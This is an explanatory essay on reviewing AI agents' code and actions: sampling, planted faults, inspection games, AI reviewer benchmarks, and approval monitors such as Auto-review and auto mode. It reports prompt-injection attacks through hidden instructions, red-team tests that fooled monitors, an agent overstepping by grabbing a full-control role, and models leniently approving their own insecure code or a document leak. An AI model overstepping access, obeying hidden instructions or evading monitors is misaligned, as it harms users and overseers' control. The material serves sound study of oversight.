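Random sampling is a slow way to find out whether reviewers notice rare dangers. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 300 random changes a day will see a harmful one about every 33 days and take nine years to see 100. A company can plant 100 harmful changes within a few weeks. If reviewers catch 60 of them, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

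The share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch helps correct the results of a random sample. If the same reviewers report faults in 2% of sampled changes but catch only 60% of planted faults, the real share of bad changes is probably nearer 3.3% (0.02/0.6). This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

US airports add images of weapons to scans of travellers' bags, partly to measure how many the screeners catch. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, managers check each screener's results every month and send those who fall below a target to remedial training. Officials replace images that nearly everyone spots and review those that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard.

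The programme had gaps that a software company could easily repeat. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports sent no results for fiscal year 2013. At some airports, the feature had been off for a long time because it did not work with new X-ray machines. The agency in charge had no procedure for identifying airports that had not reported.

Testing reviewers with planted faults is harder for code than for X-ray images. A fake gun in an X-ray image exists only on the screen, but a fault planted in code could end up in the product if a reviewer approves it, so the company needs a separate block to keep it from merging. Weapons also have familiar shapes, while code can contain kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. Engineers can plant copies of faults they already know about, but a high score on those is weak evidence that reviewers would catch an unfamiliar kind.

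### Before or after the merge

A random sample gives the same error rate whether people read it before or after the merge. Reading it beforehand also stops the bad changes in the sample, but a sample of 300 out of 30,000 changes contains only about 1% of all the bad ones. If people read the sample after the merge, nobody has to wait for them, and they can see how the code behaved in use. It therefore makes sense to read high-risk changes before the merge and to sample low-risk ones afterwards.

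A sample can prevent more harm if the company holds everything until people have read the sample. Factories do this with batches of goods, rejecting the whole batch if too many items in the sample fail. A software company that held each day's changes would stop most problems that affect 1% of them. But all 30,000 changes would wait, including urgent repairs, and agents would build on code that might never merge.

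Wikipedia has tried reviewing edits both before and after they appear on a large scale, although its volunteers aim to check every contribution of a given kind rather than a sample. In most language editions, edits appear at once and other editors undo the bad ones. Some editions use a system called FlaggedRevs to hold edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. On German Wikipedia, contributors with accounts become trusted automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

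*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after they introduced prepublication moderation. The number of bad edits that the public could see fell sharply. This is partly due to the definition of a bad edit, which was one that somebody later undid, because volunteers now undid many of these before publication. The share of edits that volunteers rejected did not clearly change, so contributors do not seem to have become more careful when they knew their work would be checked. The study could have missed moderate effects. It found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but newcomers were almost as likely to return as before.

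Tran and colleagues report that German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review edits, and a typical edit by someone without an account waited two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), and the typical wait was more than 13 days, over 150 times as long. The foundation that runs Wikipedia stopped introducing the review system to more editions in 2017, partly because setup and maintenance took too much staff time.

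Checking after publication can also be fast. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) found that volunteers who patrol new articles on English Wikipedia reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. Of the 21,218 hoax articles eventually caught, 90% were flagged within an hour of being patrolled, but one in 100 survived for more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting at least another month. These figures exclude hoaxes that nobody found.

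Much of this work also depends on software. ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long on average during these outages, though people eventually undid the edits that the program would have caught.

A company that samples changes after they merge should not expect results as good as Wikipedia's. Any visitor to Wikipedia might notice a hoax, but engineers may never look at working code again. A 1% sample also leaves 99% of changes without the kind of first check that caught most of the hoaxes. Most hoaxes did little harm while they were up, and among those that lasted at least a week, the typical one had three views a day. A faulty change to a payment system, by contrast, can affect every customer within minutes.

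### Authors who expect a check

Even a small sample may make people more careful. If a developer submits 200 changes a month, a 1% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, so habitual carelessness is likely to be noticed. A small sample does less to deter a single shortcut. If the developer gains *G* when nobody notices the shortcut and loses *L* when somebody does, taking it benefits them on average whenever the chance of a check is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). When that chance is 1%, the loss has to be at least 99 times the gain to remove the incentive. Most agents do not remember earlier reviews, so a bad result changes their behaviour only if someone uses it to correct their instructions or training.

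An agent might also behave well only when it expects a check. Game theorists study this problem in inspection games, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces back to work on arms control in the 1960s. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are opportunities to cheat, and anyone who can predict the inspections will cheat between them, so the inspector has to choose at random. If one inspection is left for four days, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect on the first day with a probability of 20%. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 25% on the second day and 33% on the third. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves that an inspector who commits to such a schedule in advance can keep the other side honest until the inspections run out, after which cheating is safe.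 An agent that could tell when the day's 300 readings were finished could also cheat safely, so giving every change its own 1% chance of being read is better than stopping at a quota. The proof also assumes that an inspection always exposes cheating, which is far from true of code review.

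## How well do AI reviewers check the work of AI agents?

An AI reviewer is a model that examines a change or a single action and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. A company can have one read all of its changes when there are too many for staff to read, such as 30,000 a day. Because the reviewer reads every change rather than a random sample, its value depends on how many faults it notices.

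Some AI reviewers are advisers, which comment on a proposed change or command and leave the decision to a person. Others are gatekeepers, which approve or block it themselves. A person may still catch a fault that an adviser misses, but if a gatekeeper misses one, the change merges or the command runs. A false alarm from an adviser wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while one from a gatekeeper blocks sound work.

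Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. If a change contains ten faults and a reviewer gives eight warnings, six of them right, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

An AI reviewer that is meant only to advise ends up deciding what gets merged if people merge whatever it does not comment on. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, so many teams may never have decided whether a change can be merged just because an AI reviewer found no problems.

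### Advising a human reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz described a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. Such a reviewer would see the corrected comparison in the online shop's discount fix, but not the checkout page that uses the customer's time zone. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 find more critical faults with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

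OpenAI put precision ahead of recall because people stop using a noisy tool. It wants the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. The first term is the expected saving from catching a real fault. The others are the cost of checking the comment and the expected damage if it is wrong.

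Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the fault would take an hour to repair later, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is more than about 21% sure of it. If the comment would save only two minutes, it isn't worth making even when it is certainly right. If the fault would take 100 hours to repair, the comment is worth making at a probability of about 0.25%. A reviewer that requires the same high confidence for every comment will therefore fail to report some unlikely but serious faults. OpenAI lets each team adjust the balance between missed faults and false alarms through written instructions.

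The automated checks that grade code during the training of OpenAI's models are instead meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and OpenAI accepts that they will be oversensitive.

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These percentages only roughly measure precision, since an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. They don't measure recall, because the 64% of Codex pull requests without comments may contain faults that the reviewer missed.

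Trębacz's team tested the reviewer's recall on faults that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. A reviewer needs to find only one case in which the code fails, such as an order placed just before midnight in another time zone, while the author has to get every case right. However, the reviewer consistently found more of the known faults in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing its computing budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code. Trębacz considers it similarly effective on both so far, based on how often it raises useful issues, but the recall test suggests it is somewhat weaker on agents' work.

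Anthropic's Code Review, announced in March 2026, uses a group of agents, much like the Claude Code team's process, and ranks the bugs it finds by severity. Anthropic reports that 16% of its own pull requests received substantive comments before it adopted the system, and 54% afterwards. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The system finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, it flagged that a one-line change would have broken the login check for a live service. The engineer said afterwards they would not have caught it.

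The rise from 16% to 54% shows that many more changes now get comments, but not necessarily that three times as many bugs are caught. Anthropic also says that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but findings they ignore without marking don't count against the system. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell these reviewers and produced the figures themselves.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

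The most informative outside test is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). "Lights-off" means that AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 1,000 code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewers didn't know that each change contained a bug.

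The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% of all the bugs. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells its Copilot tools, one of which ran the reviewers, but the leading models came from other companies.

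Two other tests produced much lower scores:

| Test | Faults to find | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, March 2026 | Issues that people raised in 350 pull requests | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,000 bugs, half of them caught before the merge | 71.9% |
| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | 174 bugs found after the merge | About 33% |

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models that were current in March and scored them on every kind of issue that people had raised, including matters of judgment. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) came out in November but used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2. The original human reviewers had missed all of its bugs before the merge.

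How a model gets its information matters too. Kumar's models did worse when they received more of the surrounding code, whereas OpenAI's reviewer did better with access to the repository. This is probably because Kumar gave the models a fixed bundle of text, while OpenAI let its reviewer search for what it needed.

Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a finished product from Google. Their AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a team that judged the tool by the quality of its comments would think it a good reviewer. But it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

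Sellers' rankings are less reliable. Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs* ranks Augment's own product first, with 65% precision and 55% recall. OpenAI's reviewer had the highest precision (68%) and the lowest recall (29%), which fits OpenAI's stated choice to favor precision over recall. Claude Code found 51% of the issues, but only 23% of its comments were right. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of less than 1% marked incorrect, though the two figures may cover different products and define a correct comment differently.

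CodeRabbit came fifth of the seven on a score that combines precision and recall. But it came first on the same kind of score in a ranking by an outside company, Martian, according to an article on CodeRabbit's own site, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026). Martian based that ranking on how developers responded to comments on real pull requests. Martian also runs a test on a fixed set of changes. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, that test, Augment's and one by a third company, Greptile, all derive from the same collection of 50 pull requests. Qodo sells a competing reviewer, but it is right that agreement among those tests would be weak confirmation.

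### What AI reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and described the actual bug in 56.2%. The reviewers spent most of their effort reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps ran any code.

Some AI reviewers accepted the author's account of the change. In a task from the web-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Agents write fluent descriptions of their changes, so a reviewer that trusts these descriptions may be checking whether the explanation makes sense instead of whether the code works.

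AI reviewers found bugs much more easily when the bugs were visible in the diff itself. They had more trouble with larger changes and with changes that mixed several kinds of files. Both results matter for agents' work because pull requests have been getting longer.

The reviewers also did worse on company code. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two large private code collections, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The private code was also absent from the models' training data, which may have included information about popular open-source projects.

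The paper estimates that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. This is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821). Nobody tested people and the AI working together, and the estimate assumes that people read as carefully as they did before they had an AI reviewer. If they stop reading and rely on the AI's comments, the catch rate falls to 71.9%. People were also better than AI at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, which seldom show up in a count of incidents.

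Yang and colleagues measured recall but not precision. Opus 5 left about six comments per change, so at 30,000 changes a day it would produce about 180,000 comments. Checking each for two minutes would take 6,000 hours, not much less than the 7,500 hours needed to read every change for 15 minutes. Every change in the test contained a bug, so ordinary changes would probably draw fewer comments, and the agents that wrote the code could deal with many comments themselves. The calculation still shows why OpenAI was willing to miss some bugs to keep the number of comments down.

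Cost is a smaller obstacle. At $2.97 each, 30,000 reviews would cost about $89,000 a day. At the $15 to $25 that Anthropic quoted in March for an average Code Review, they would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day.

### Letting an AI reviewer block code

A gatekeeper must both report faults and decide whether they are serious enough to stop a change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models in this role. Each model reviewed the same 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a closer reading. The models could read the code and write their own tests, and had to pass or fail each change.

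Users can set how much effort these models put into a task, and more effort costs more. The results at the lowest and highest of the three settings tested were:

| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
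| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one change in six were wrong, as in a larger set of agents' work on Django, 8.8% of the changes accepted by Opus at high effort would still be wrong, compared with 16.7% without a reviewer. The review roughly halves the share of accepted changes that are wrong, for 12 cents a change. That is a bargain for an extra check, but poor protection if nothing else checks changes before they enter the shared code.

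The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check something the original request never asked for, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. An AI model made that judgment, and no person repeated it. The sample is also small and comes from a single project. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses this kind of gate, so they had little reason to make it look weak.

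At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. None of the reviews without recorded reasoning ended in a rejection. A company that lowers the effort to save money may therefore get some automated rubber-stamping.

Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 changes that it reviewed a second time at high effort. An agent would therefore gain little by resubmitting unchanged work, though it could still revise the work until a version passed.

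### Letting an AI reviewer approve actions

Auto-review, released in April 2026, decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may take a particular action. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but not reach the network. To do anything outside the sandbox, it has to ask the user. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers instead, considering what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI uses a separate agent because one trying to finish a task has a reason to treat a refusal as an obstacle.

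Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of 3.

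Real dangers were too rare in this traffic to measure recall, so OpenAI used test cases:

| Test cases | Share that Auto-review caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as sending data the user did not mean to share | 90.3% |
| Actions caused by hidden instructions, in three categories of attack | 99.3% |
| Actions caused by hidden instructions, in all categories | 90.2% |
| Difficult cases from a test called MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

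Hidden instructions are text that an attacker places in a web page or file so that an agent will read and obey it. OpenAI says most of the misses in the wider set of attacks were not very serious. For MonitoringBench, it counted as a catch if Auto-review would have denied at least one action in the sequence, which is easier than denying every harmful one.

If all seven denials in the snapshot were justified and Auto-review caught 90% of real dangers, about one dangerous action would get through for every 13,000 actions. This estimate is rough because invented cases may be easier or harder than real ones. It also leaves out any harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. OpenAI says its own testers misled Auto-review, and that the system does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

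Anthropic's auto mode does a similar job in Claude Code. A detector scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The agent can read files and edit files within the project without approval. A second model, the classifier, judges most other actions. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. This avoids the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in reviewers that accepted the author's description.

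The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

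The trade is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage lets through one more dangerous action than the filter alone, but also about 800 more harmless ones. Five blocks in six are still mistakes because dangerous actions are so rare. A false alarm usually makes the agent try again instead of interrupting the user, so auto mode can work with more false alarms than an adviser can. But auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the filter alone would reach 20 after about 235 harmless actions.

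The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to overwrite its history. A careful user can avoid this mistake by remembering what they meant, which no outside reviewer can do.

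### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic has since improved the classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its trial with paid testers. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks used to strengthen it.

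Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with hidden instructions. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop, and the result mainly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks.

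In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, although the attacks were different and many took place in a web browser. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. But the testers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, which should not have given Claude an advantage.

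Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found harm in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than either test, because the proportion of sessions flagged may differ between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally safe. This explanation remains possible even though Anthropic found the same gap at every level of severity. The share of all sessions that ended in serious harm would be a better measure.

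Auto mode has prevented some serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one case, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role gave far more power than the employee had requested.

### Do people have less to review?

For single actions, AI review saves people work because it removes nearly all the approval prompts. The evidence on code changes is less encouraging. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads and 2,590 survey responses, all from one large software company. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

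Of the developers asked, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made the quality worse. 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said it had made them slower. But developers who used AI review more, or saw more of its comments, had no less trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests. Those who had used it themselves reported slightly more trouble.

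AI review probably did not cause that extra trouble. One interviewee built a review agent because code review alone could have filled eight hours a day, and others may also have turned to AI because they were already overloaded. If so, AI review could be helping them even though they still have more trouble than colleagues with less to review. The survey is weak evidence of how much AI review helps, because its response rate was only 9% and it measured how people felt about their workload, not how long they spent on it. It is still good evidence that AI review has not solved the problem.

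Total review time can rise even when AI makes each review faster. Pull requests rose by 35.7% at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. With that increase, if AI cut the time per review by 20%, people would spend about 9% more time on review (0.8 × 1.357 ≈ 1.09). The time per review would have to fall by about 26% to keep the total the same.

Faster review may also attract more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment in open-source projects. At first, projects that adopted it saw a sharp rise in pull requests and more work for maintainers. Human contributions later declined, but the rise in pull requests from bots lasted. The projects handled people's pull requests more efficiently, but those from bots took longer to review and merge. Tunc concludes that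 AI review made reviewing more efficient but added to the maintainers' burden.

A study by the software company Atlassian found a clearer benefit. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-generated article, reports that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% across more than 1,900 code repositories that used Atlassian's AI reviewer, and that people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Atlassian was evaluating its own product and did not use a randomised comparison. Its result doesn't contradict the others, because each pull request may finish sooner while people have more of them to review.

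AI comments also create work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of those asked said the AI missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said its comments were too long or complicated at least that often. And 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. One interviewee avoided running AI reviews on colleagues' pull requests because whoever starts the review becomes responsible for checking every comment.

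Respondents' most popular measure was a review before submission, by the author or an AI tool, so that the author can fix obvious faults before a colleague sees the change. Used this way, the same AI reviewer can save the colleague time instead of giving them more comments to read. For the discount fix, the developer who assigned the task would answer the AI's question about time zones before asking anyone else to review the code.

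## Can an AI reviewer be trusted when it shares the author's weaknesses?

The agent that fixed the online shop's discount codes assumed the same time zone in its code and its test. An AI reviewer is useful only if its mistakes differ from the author's, and one built on the same model may well make the same assumption and approve the change.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same changes, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% still get through. Most pairs fall somewhere in between because they have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of bad changes, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

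*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation | Bad changes that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If 300 of a day's 30,000 changes are bad and two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, about 3 get past both reviewers when their misses are independent. When their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 16 or 17 get past both.

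Adding copies of the same reviewer beyond the second barely helps. Suppose each copy misses 10% of bad changes, and that all copies reach the same verdict on half of the bad changes and decide independently on the other half. The correlation between any two copies is then 0.5. Two copies together miss 5.5% of bad changes, and five still miss just over 5%. The Claude Code team uses several agents to search for bugs and others to vote on the findings, but paddo points out that all of the agents are Claude.

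### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

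Using a reviewer from a different company than the author model helps less than one might expect. In one of their datasets, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

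Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. They also underrated stronger models, because a grader that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake. An AI reviewer could likewise mark good code as wrong.

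*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If code reviewers' misses were correlated at the models' average of 0.77, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss 7.9% of them. At 0.2, the middle of the human range, they would both miss 2.8%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because a forecast can be slightly wrong, while a reviewer either catches a fault or misses it. Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to code review either, because those questions offer only a few tempting wrong answers and code can go wrong in many more ways.

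Correlated errors do the most damage when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A team might therefore do better to investigate every reviewer's warning than to wait for a majority to agree, since reviewers that all miss the same fault would outvote the one that noticed it. But a person or program would then have to sort out the additional false alarms.

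### A model reviewing its own work

Besides making the same mistakes, models tend to overrate output like their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which models preferred their own answers, and those of similar models, to other models' answers. One explanation is that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, which includes their own.

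Khullar and colleagues had models judge the same code or action either in a new conversation, as material from a user, or as a follow-up to their own earlier work. Across ten models, ratings were often more lenient in the follow-up. In one test, instructions hidden in code comments had led a model to write insecure code. The model was up to five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared to be its own earlier work as when it appeared to come from a user.

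The models were lenient mostly toward bad work, which made their ratings less informative. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, they scored a working solution higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when they rated the code in the same response that produced it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when asked as a follow-up to its own action. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings, so the bias seems to come from how the conversation is laid out.

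Teams that let a coding agent approve its own work at the end of a session have good reason to review the code in a new conversation instead, as the Claude Code team does with its second agent. This takes little extra effort, but it removes only the leniency. A new copy of the model has the same training as the old one, so it would have the same mistaken belief about how time zones work.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found that starting a new conversation did little on its own to improve a model's review. The experiment used 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On a score that combines precision and recall, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clearer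 gain using some of the same data, before an audit removed one run of uncertain origin.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In Song's study, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the model reviewing in the original conversation had not just made the mistakes it was checking. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model judged work it had just produced, and much less or none on fixed examples from elsewhere. A company that tests a self-reviewing agent on a standard set of faulty code will therefore probably overestimate how well the agent checks its own code.

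### Adding a reviewer from another company

paddo, a developer who has a second model review changes after Claude has reviewed them, published a log of the results. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, Codex, Grok or Gemini carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already passed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

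These are one person's records, and paddo calls them "a signal, not a benchmark." The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and it had never seen some of the bugs because some code changed between the two reviews. The biggest gap is that nobody ran Claude a second time on the same changes. If a second Claude review had found serious bugs in 20 of the 51 cases, most of the benefit would have come from looking twice.

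paddo's tests on past changes give some reason to think that a second look by the same model would find less. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs at different effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. Repeating a review helps with random slips but not with mistakes that a model makes every time. On one change, though, every model from every company failed.

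Song's experiment includes the comparison that the log lacks. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The single review by Claude missed 94 errors and the one by GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad changes would both miss 3.8%.

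However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. That difference could be due to chance, so much of the mixed pair's gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song scored the reviews with an automatic matching program that nobody checked by hand, and it may have undercounted Claude's findings because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English. That could also explain some of the mixed pair's advantage.

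A second model can even make things worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming puzzles and then review their own or each other's. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
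|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 of the 10 that had failed and broke 13 of the 106 that worked. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it also repaired 3 of the failures but broke only 3 working solutions. Ten failures are too few to establish whether an outside reviewer repairs more of Claude's mistakes than Claude does. Of GPT-5.5's 33 failed solutions, Claude repaired 26 and GPT-5.5 repaired 21, so self-review was still useful.

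Claude probably succeeded with GPT-5.5's drafts more because of its skill than because it is a different model, since it did slightly better writing the solutions alone, at about half the cost. A team that wants a second reviewer should therefore look for a model that is both skilled and different from the author. The team should also let the reviewer report problems instead of rewriting the code, and have each report tested before the author acts on it.

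### Is checking easier than writing?

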